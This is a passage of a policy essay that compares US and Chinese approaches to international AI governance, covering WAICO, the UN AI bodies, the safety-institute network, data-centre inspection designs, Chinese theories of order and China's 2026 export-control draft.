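Critics see a network centred on China. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), published by an Australian think tank, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving" and predicts that they will spread standards that ignore political rights. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who thinks China promotes openness because it still needs foreign models, chips and talent. Members may also have commercial motives, since Grigorenko said that taking part would help Russia promote its technology abroad. Kazakhstan's president,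 Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's "leadership" in founding WAICO, so at least one member does not see it as a group of equals.

The Strategist also notes that few countries supported the space-weapons treaty that China and Russia drafted, and suggests that China's AI diplomacy could also attract little support. The comparison is weak because the treaty would have restricted its members, whereas WAICO offers training and technology and asks for little in return. WAICO should therefore find members more easily.

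In Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. That is only about seven places per country per year if they are shared equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. Xi also promised AI centres with six regional organisations, including the African Union and ASEAN. If China runs the training and the centres itself, recipients will deal with Beijing separately, and WAICO will matter less than its membership suggests.

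The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China proposed in 2013 and hosts in Beijing, shows that a country can dominate an institution's rules without keeping all the benefits for its friends. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that requires a three-quarters majority, and every president so far has been Chinese. Yet Britain, France and Germany were founding members, the bank has financed many projects together with the World Bank, and its largest borrower is India, one of China's rivals.

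WAICO's voting rule and budget would be the first useful evidence. If China pays most of the costs and also appoints the head, other members will find it hard to oppose Beijing even if each has one vote. WAICO's purchases would be stronger evidence. If a Kenyan ministry asked for help running an American or French model and got it, that would be good evidence for the first reading. If every project used Chinese models on Chinese hardware, the second would be more likely, although cheap Chinese models might simply be the best choice for a poor country. The hardest test would be whether WAICO adopted a safety standard that a leading Chinese model failed.

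### The UN bodies, the institutes' network and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals and publish an annual summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The other is a global dialogue, in which governments and others discuss AI governance once a year. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can make binding rules. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, and the United States voted against.

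At the dialogue in July 2026, Washington argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Beijing presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Each argument favours what that country's companies sell or give away, and neither government asked for a limit on dangerous models.

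The panel has no power to enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing, but it could help them define the terms of one. The two governments have not defined superintelligence or settled which incidents deserve a warning. Beijing would accept a definition from scientists of many nationalities more easily than an American one, but American officials who opposed the panel might not accept its definition.

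Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He cannot make governments negotiate one. A year would be very short for agreeing on inspection powers, since the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade of talks. It could be enough for an agreement to share warnings. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt an IAEA convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents likely to affect their neighbours. China and the United States are both parties.

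The network of national AI safety institutes, a group of capable states, began work in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founders were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Their experts have tested models together to see whether different teams get the same results. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name to emphasise measurement. China does not belong, although it has set up CnAISDA as a counterpart to the institutes. Kenya is the only country in both the network and WAICO.

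The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a joint declaration of 9 November 2026, signed by six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but accept no deadlines or common limits on risk. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

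Two leading American developers signed, making a promise that their own government did not, and a company can let in outside testers without waiting for a treaty. But the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to do so. Beijing is also unlikely to regard a company's promise as a substitute for a government's, given how much its doctrine stresses agreements between states.

| Body | Who belongs | Main task | China | United States |
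|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 individual experts | assess the evidence | supports a central UN role | voted against its membership |
| UN global dialogue | all UN members | discuss governance | takes part | takes part |
| WAICO | 38 founding states by November 2026 | training, technology, standards | founder and host | outside |
| Network of safety institutes | ten founding members | compare testing methods | outside | founding member |
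| Paris Call | six states, ten companies | outside testing and alerts | did not sign | did not sign |

Only the two UN bodies involve both China and the United States, and they have the least to do with individual models. The network is closer to the technical work, but it does not include China, whose models its American members most want to understand.

### Global rules at the Shenzhen summit

At the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed any global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged China and the United States to coordinate on AI security risks.

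The gap was narrower than it first looks. Trump also said superintelligence has harmful elements that need careful management, and according to the Chinese foreign ministry's account he called for cooperation on it, EconoTimes reports. That account mentions no specific safety mechanism. Xi was asking Trump for coordination between two governments, which Trump had already accepted in September. Xi had made his case for worldwide rules in Shanghai in July, when he called for a consensus-based framework with an important role for the United Nations. His audience there included many developing countries.

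Xi can consistently support both talks with Washington and a treaty at the United Nations. If Trump rejects global rules in principle, a US-China agreement could not become the basis for a wider one, at least while he is president. But he may object only to rules that other countries write for American companies.

### Who could send inspectors into a data centre?

One case shows how the designs differ. Suppose a whistleblower reports that a leading developer has secretly trained a model above an agreed limit, and only inspectors inside its data centre could confirm it. The centre might be in Texas, in the Chinese province of Guizhou, or in Abu Dhabi, where American companies are building some of their largest sites. No international body can order this inspection today, so each design would need a new treaty or an order from the UN Security Council.

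The Security Council can compel a country to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991. But China and the United States can each veto its resolutions, so it could never compel either of them. In an open treaty body, each government would instead consent to inspections when it joined, and a council of members would vote on each one.

The voting rule for inspections would matter a great deal. Chinese doctrine favours consensus. If an organisation had 38 members and each independently had a 95 percent chance of approving an inspection, all of them would approve only about 14 percent of the time. Real governments don't decide independently, and the country under suspicion would almost certainly refuse, so a consensus rule would let it block the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a "challenge" inspection of a suspected site goes ahead unless three-quarters of the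 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. China accepted this rule when it joined the convention.

WAICO could not inspect data centres in Texas, because the United States is not a member. It could inspect one in Guizhou only if its members gave it that power and China accepted it. Almost all the leading developers in WAICO's member states are Chinese, so its inspectors would mostly inspect China. Beijing has little reason to want such inspections while the United States is exempt from them.

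A group of capable states has the reverse problem if China is not a member. The institutes' network could agree on joint inspections in Texas if Washington wished, but not in Guizhou unless China joined. Members could press an outsider to admit inspectors by refusing to sell it chips, but Beijing would see that as the kind of imposition its doctrine opposes.

Two powers can give each other the right to carry out inspections by treaty, without needing an international body to authorise them. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and inspectors from Moscow did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could also make a set number of short-notice visits without anyone else's approval. An AI treaty could copy this, but China has never let a rival inspect its most sensitive sites except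 by invitation.

| Who would authorise the inspection | Texas | Guizhou | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | blocked by an American veto | blocked by a Chinese veto | possible if neither power vetoed it |
| Council of an open treaty body | if the United States had joined | if China had joined | if the Emirates had joined |
| WAICO, with new powers | no | if China accepted the power | if the Emirates had joined |
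| Group of capable states | if the United States agreed | only if China joined | with Emirati consent |
| US-China treaty | China could demand it | the United States could demand it | only with Emirati consent |

Domestic law could also delay or limit inspections. When the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law that lets officials seek a search warrant if a plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors. AI companies would probably demand similar protection, and a judge could then delay an inspection that both governments had already approved. The Chinese government could more easily make a company admit inspectors, but its secrecy laws might restrict what they could take out of the country.

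Abu Dhabi is the hardest case for a two-power treaty. Washington could order an American company to cooperate, but it could not give Chinese inspectors the right to enter a building in another country. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem under the INF Treaty because both had based missiles in other countries in Europe. They solved it through separate agreements in which the host countries allowed inspections. Such agreements are manageable with a handful of hosts. If large data centres spread to dozens of countries, it would be simpler to get permission in advance through a body open to all of them, even if China and the United States went on inspecting each other separately.

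## Whether ideas of order explain what China does

No one can inspect a data centre in Guizhou without China's consent, so it matters what leads Beijing to give or refuse it. For ideas of order to be the explanation, four claims have to be true:

1. Chinese scholars hold these ideas.
2. Officials share them.
3. The ideas affect officials' decisions.
4. Those decisions differ from the ones that interest alone would produce.

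The explanation fails if any of these is false. Even if each were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 41 percent (0.8⁴).

### What scholars and the public believe

Qin, Zhao, Yan and Ren plainly hold the ideas they publish, but they may not be typical of their profession. In *How China Sees the World*, Feng, He and Li surveyed international relations scholars who attended an annual conference in Beijing between 2014 and 2017. They collected more than 1,200 questionnaires and read articles from five leading Chinese journals.

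Most respondents thought relations with the United States were neither good nor bad. They expected the biggest problems to come from Taiwan and the disputes in the South and East China Seas, and did not expect China to replace the United States as the dominant power in the foreseeable future. In an earlier survey by Feng and He, from the summer of 2012, almost half of the Chinese specialists on the United States who responded expected American dominance to last another ten years.

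These answers are about power and territory, the usual concerns of Western realists. The journals were also divided mainly along familiar lines, with realists expecting China's rise to bring conflict with the United States and liberals putting more weight on trade and shared problems. The scholars were fairly evenly split on whether China should form binding alliances, which Beijing rejects, so they were not simply repeating official policy. But the reported results do not show how many scholars accept relationality or tianxia, and the results predate the trade war that began in 2018.

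CISS, the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, has more recent data on the public. Its *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports an online survey of adults in mainland China, conducted in July and September 2025, with 2,000 valid responses and quotas for age, gender, region and urban or rural residence. Respondents scored 17 possible threats to China from 1 to 5. Strategic competition with the United States came first, at 3.60, and a technological blockade came third, at 3.28. Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI came thirteenth, at 2.86.

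About 79 percent of respondents agreed that Washington was trying to contain China, and 85 percent supported trade countermeasures against the United States. Their most common reason for supporting countermeasures was to protect national dignity, ahead of protecting industries or gaining leverage in negotiations. A relational theorist would expect people to care this much about respect, though nationalists in most countries would probably answer similarly.

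CISS also ran an experiment in which some respondents read positive, negative or neutral news reports before rating the United States out of 100, while others read nothing. The average rating was 48 after positive reports, 35 after negative ones and 41 with no report. The government has great influence over Chinese news, so it could probably make the public more receptive to an AI agreement if it wanted one. Public opinion is therefore a weak explanation for its policy.

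American researchers found similar attitudes in a survey from April to June 2025. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* (Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues) reports that only 17 percent of respondents regarded the United States as a friend, but a majority wanted Beijing to mix cooperation with containment. *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues) reports overwhelming support in the same survey for a Chinese leadership role. Respondents disagreed about whether China should share that role or dominate, although the official doctrine of sovereign equality is supposed to have settled that question.

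### From scholars to officials

All four theorists have had some access to government. *Reconceptualizing International Order*, by Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller, lists their posts. Qin was president of China Foreign Affairs University and has sat on a foreign ministry advisory panel for public diplomacy. Yan is an adjunct professor at the National Defense University and founded the World Peace Forum, where policymakers meet think-tank experts. Ren was a first secretary at the Chinese embassy in Japan, and Zhao works at a research academy under the State Council.

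These posts make it likely that foreign policy officials know the theories. Xiong and colleagues claim no more than this, and accept that nobody can conclusively link the theories to particular policies. *Decoding Chinese concepts for the global order*, a 2018 report by the German research institute MERICS, notes that scholars and officials often have similar schooling, so they could think alike without either group having persuaded the other. But the report also found that the scholars' focus on relationships often conflicts with sovereignty and the equality of states, so similar schooling has not produced a single view.

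The state may also influence the scholars. HCSS, a Dutch think tank, says Chinese scholars work within limits set by the Party's propaganda system, and many Chinese think tanks answer to a particular ministry. An essay that praises official policy may only show what its author was free to publish. The state evidently did not dictate Zhao's theory, however, and has not adopted it. He was publishing it years before Xi's Moscow speech on a shared future, and he still wants an institution above states, which Beijing rejects.

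In *China's Approach to AI Development and Governance*, Ren (2025) applies his thinking to AI, arguing that the United States and China would widen access to the technology more by cooperating than by competing. This is close to Beijing's position. Regardless of what its scholars thought about symbiosis, a country short of advanced American chips would also want such cooperation.

### How China formed its position on AI

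*Different fields, different appropriateness?* (Zhang 2025, *Cooperation and Conflict*) examines how China arrived at a position on AI before presenting it abroad. It uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a field, an arena in which people compete over something they all value. Zhang found different ideas of appropriate AI governance in security, technology and diplomacy, depending on what was at stake in each field and who dominated it. China's overall position came out of competition among these ideas. Zhang chose China as a hard case because one would expect a centralised state to have a single view from the start.

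If Zhang is right, ideas of international order should matter most where diplomats are in charge, for example in drafting a UN resolution, and less when security officials decide whether a foreigner may enter a laboratory.

China's domestic AI rules have other origins. Sheehan (2024) traced the regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to the Party's long-standing worries about online content. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers then argued over the details. Ideas from outside government clearly affected these decisions, but they were mostly about technology and censorship.

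The founding of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, is better documented than most decisions. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, reports that foreign contacts told China in 2024 that it would need a safety institute even to be considered for the new international network. Chinese experts concerned about safety pressed the government to create one, and parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The government settled on an association of existing bodies, reportedly under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. Foreign pressure, expert advice and competition between agencies all had visible effects, but a theory of international order did not. A wish to avoid exclusion is, however, consistent with sovereign equality.

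### Rival explanations at their strongest

Relative power explains the most with the fewest assumptions. If it drives policy, a country that is behind will prefer talks to inspections, object to limits that preserve the leader's advantage, and ask stronger states to act first. China has done all of this in nuclear arms control and is doing much of it in AI. The main exception is the nuclear test ban treaty, if Johnston is right that China signed it partly for its reputation. A defender of the power explanation can reply that reputation is also an interest. But if interests include reputation, dignity and equal treatment, the explanation fits almost any decision and depends on the ideas it was supposed to replace.

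The Party's concern with control at home explains some Chinese behavior that the pursuit of power does not. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces most of the binding AI rules, focused first on what it calls "content security", meaning the political risks of what models produce. A government with this priority would fear foreign inspectors even if no military secrets were at stake, because they might see how it censors models or monitors users. It would also have its own reason to keep AI under human command. But control does not always come first. Sheehan writes that after the release of ChatGPT showed how far behind China was, the leadership reconsidered its balance between controlling technology companies and encouraging them, and gave the NDRC the job of coordinating AI policy.

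Rivalry between ministries could explain why China seems to want different things at different meetings. The cyberspace regulator knows most about mandatory testing but has little experience dealing with foreign officials. The foreign ministry has that experience, and its arms-control department now coordinates the ministry's work on AI. If that department led the next delegation, it might talk to American officials more about intentions and trust, whereas the NDRC might talk about computing power and growth. This explanation predicts inconsistency better than it predicts what China will finally accept. Outsiders also find these rivalries hard to observe, and Sheehan calls parts of his account informed speculation.

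The explanation that China learns from foreign experts has the best support on loss of control, a risk Western researchers had discussed for years before it appeared in Chinese standards. The committee that wrote China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* has since set up a working group on AI safety and security, and its list of risks is guiding new technical standards. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that joint research intensified even as cooperation between the two governments on AI policy broke down, which would count against the view that cooperation depends on the state of the relationship. But Chinese engineers might have reached the same conclusions about loss of control by observing problems in their own models, and a government that learns about a danger may still not accept limits on it.

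### The export-control draft of October 2026

Chinese officials have long criticised technological monopolies and barriers, and in Shanghai in July 2026 Xi called for open-source development and sharing. On 16 October, Beijing proposed widening its own export controls. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), issued jointly by the commerce and science ministries, would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. The ministries invited comments until 15 November but required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies at once, including transfers already under way.

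The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. Xinhua reports that the banned technologies include using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the restricted ones include using AI to help find software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data.

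The controls have wide exemptions. They don't cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, and new open-source releases would get near-automatic licences. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but a company that installed a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers would need a licence. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, so the first effect on them was administrative.

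The commerce ministry told Xinhua that the draft targeted no country and was meant to keep dangerous technology from non-state actors and AI under human control. Officials and experts quoted in China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) called it compatible with "high-level openness". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes it as part of China's competition with Washington. In China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), the trade specialist Wendy Cutler warns that the United States may retaliate. In July, Trivium China was already discussing reports that the ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about export controls, so the plan was not simply a reaction to the September summit.

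The draft is consistent with the wording of Chinese doctrine, since the 2025 action plan promised open flows only of "non-sensitive" technology. A government worried about misuse should also want the ban on exporting tools for malicious code. But Beijing alone would decide what counts as sensitive, and it objects when Washington uses the same power to restrict chips. Chinese analysts told Global Times that the list needed updating because China, which used to rely on foreign technology, now also exports its own. The relative-power account predicts almost exactly this explanation.

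Power is a less direct explanation for China's generous treatment of open-source models, though giving models away wins users and pushes American companies to lower their prices. A harder test of the doctrine of openness will come when a Chinese developer wants to publish a model that officials consider strategically valuable. If officials refused or delayed the release for a long time, that would show that openness depended on China being behind in AI.

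One clause fits relationality surprisingly well. The ministry promises members of WAICO, the Shanghai-based AI organisation, easier access to technology for training, sharing and joint rule-making. In Qin's theory, the right rule depends on the relationship, and under this clause a Kenyan ministry could get better terms than an Indian one because Kenya joined. Such preferential treatment is hard to reconcile with Beijing's objection to "discriminatory and exclusionary arrangements", even if India is free to join. It is also ordinary trade policy, and the United States has long given allies easier access to controlled technology.

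### Predictions on which the accounts differ

The accounts lead to different expectations in four situations. The table includes the Chinese ideas with the clearest implications for each.

| Account | Reciprocal inspection | Talks during a crisis | Unequal limits | Restraint once ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationality | accepted after years of good conduct | likely to lapse as the relationship worsens | acceptable between close partners | likely toward partners |
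| Humane authority | the leading state opens first | continue, to show responsibility | rejected if the leader exempts itself | yes, and visibly |
| Sovereign equality | accepted on identical terms | no clear prediction | rejected even when they favour China | no clear prediction |
| Relative power | accepted when China would learn more than it reveals | continue if useful | accepted when they favour China | only if racing endangers China too |
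| Party control | resisted where it exposes censorship or surveillance | continue if they do not look weak at home | accepted if domestic control is safe | yes, for models that threaten the Party |
| Ministry rivalry | depends on the lead ministry | technical contacts may outlast political ones | depends on the lead ministry | depends on the lead ministry |
| Foreign learning | accepted once experts think it works | continue among experts | judged on technical merit | yes, if evidence of danger is strong |

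Most of what China has done so far does not separate the accounts well.

| Observation | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Arms-control talks suspended over Taiwan, 2024 | relationality, sovereign equality, relative power | none clearly |
| CnAISDA founded, 2025 | ministry rivalry, foreign learning, relative power | none clearly |
| Ten American entities put on an export-restriction list, June 2026 | relationality, sovereign equality, relative power | none clearly |
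| Incident channel agreed amid a dispute over copied models, September 2026 | relative power, foreign learning | relationality, weakly |
| Easier exports for WAICO members, draft of October 2026 | relationality, relative power | sovereign equality |
| Support for the unequal Non-Proliferation Treaty | relative power, foreign learning | sovereign equality |

A relational theorist, an official and a realist would all have predicted roughly the same announcement of restrictions in June, but they would explain it differently. MOFCOM (2026) described the restrictions partly as a response to Washington's listing of more Chinese firms as military companies, only weeks after the May summit. The relational theorist would see China punishing a partner for breaking the terms of the relationship, the official would see one equal responding to another, and the realist would see a threat meant to discourage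 the next listing.

The events of September are a little more informative. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) answered the American accusations of distillation on 9 September. Just over two weeks later, China agreed to the incident channel. If cooperation closely followed the state of US-China relations, the dispute should have delayed that agreement. But the dispute came during a run of friendly summits, and a crisis over Taiwan would be a much better test.

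This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much an observation can contribute. Suppose someone thinks relationality and relative power are equally likely to be the better account. If the 2024 suspension had an 80 percent chance of happening under relationality and a 60 percent chance under relative power, learning of it should raise their confidence in relationality only from 50 to 57 percent. Now suppose instead that China accepted closer monitoring after years of good relations, while its laboratories still trailed and the monitoring technology had not changed. If that had a 50 percent chance under relationality and a 10 percent chance under relative power, their confidence should rise from 50 to 83 percent.

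American developers still lead in AI, so no one can yet observe whether China would show restraint at the frontier. Solar power, where China dominates panel manufacturing, is an imperfect substitute. The October draft would restrict the export of 12 solar technologies. Beijing is using its lead to keep others from catching up, which relative power explains much better than humane authority does. But solar panels pose no danger that China would share, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would treat an AI system that frightened its own leaders.

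### The United States and its own model

American conduct would fail a similar test. Under the arms-control model, a country should keep an agreement while inspections show that the other side is complying. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. The Trump administration objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles. Those were reasons to want a different deal, but a Chinese negotiator could fairly conclude that passing inspections does not guarantee that the United States will keep an agreement.

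Washington also departs from its stated support for open markets. Trivium China noted in July that the United States was moving to restrict imports of Chinese open models just as Beijing was moving to restrict their export. Relative power would explain both policies without reference to Confucian ideas or Western liberalism.

Rivalry between agencies is an American problem too. Asia Society names nine American offices and departments that help govern frontier AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but participation is voluntary. Members of Congress have their own views. In May, Semafor quoted the Republican senator James Lankford as supporting a dialogue so that there would be "some kind of international agreement". Deducing American policy from a single theory of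 order would be the same mistake as deducing Chinese policy from Qin alone.

Ideas have nevertheless mattered in Washington. Morton Halperin, who helped define arms control with Thomas Schelling in 1961, was responsible for arms-control planning at the Pentagon later that decade, as the government prepared for strategic arms talks with Moscow. Both superpowers already wanted to avoid nuclear war, and the theory gave American officials a way to pursue that goal through specified limits that each side could check. Once Beijing has decided that it wants an agreement on AI, Chinese ideas could similarly influence who attends the talks, which issues come first and how the text is worded. Historians can trace Halperin's role through declassified files and interviews. The equivalent Chinese records are closed, so the lack of a proven link between Chinese theorists and policy is weaker evidence against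 their influence than it would be in the American case.
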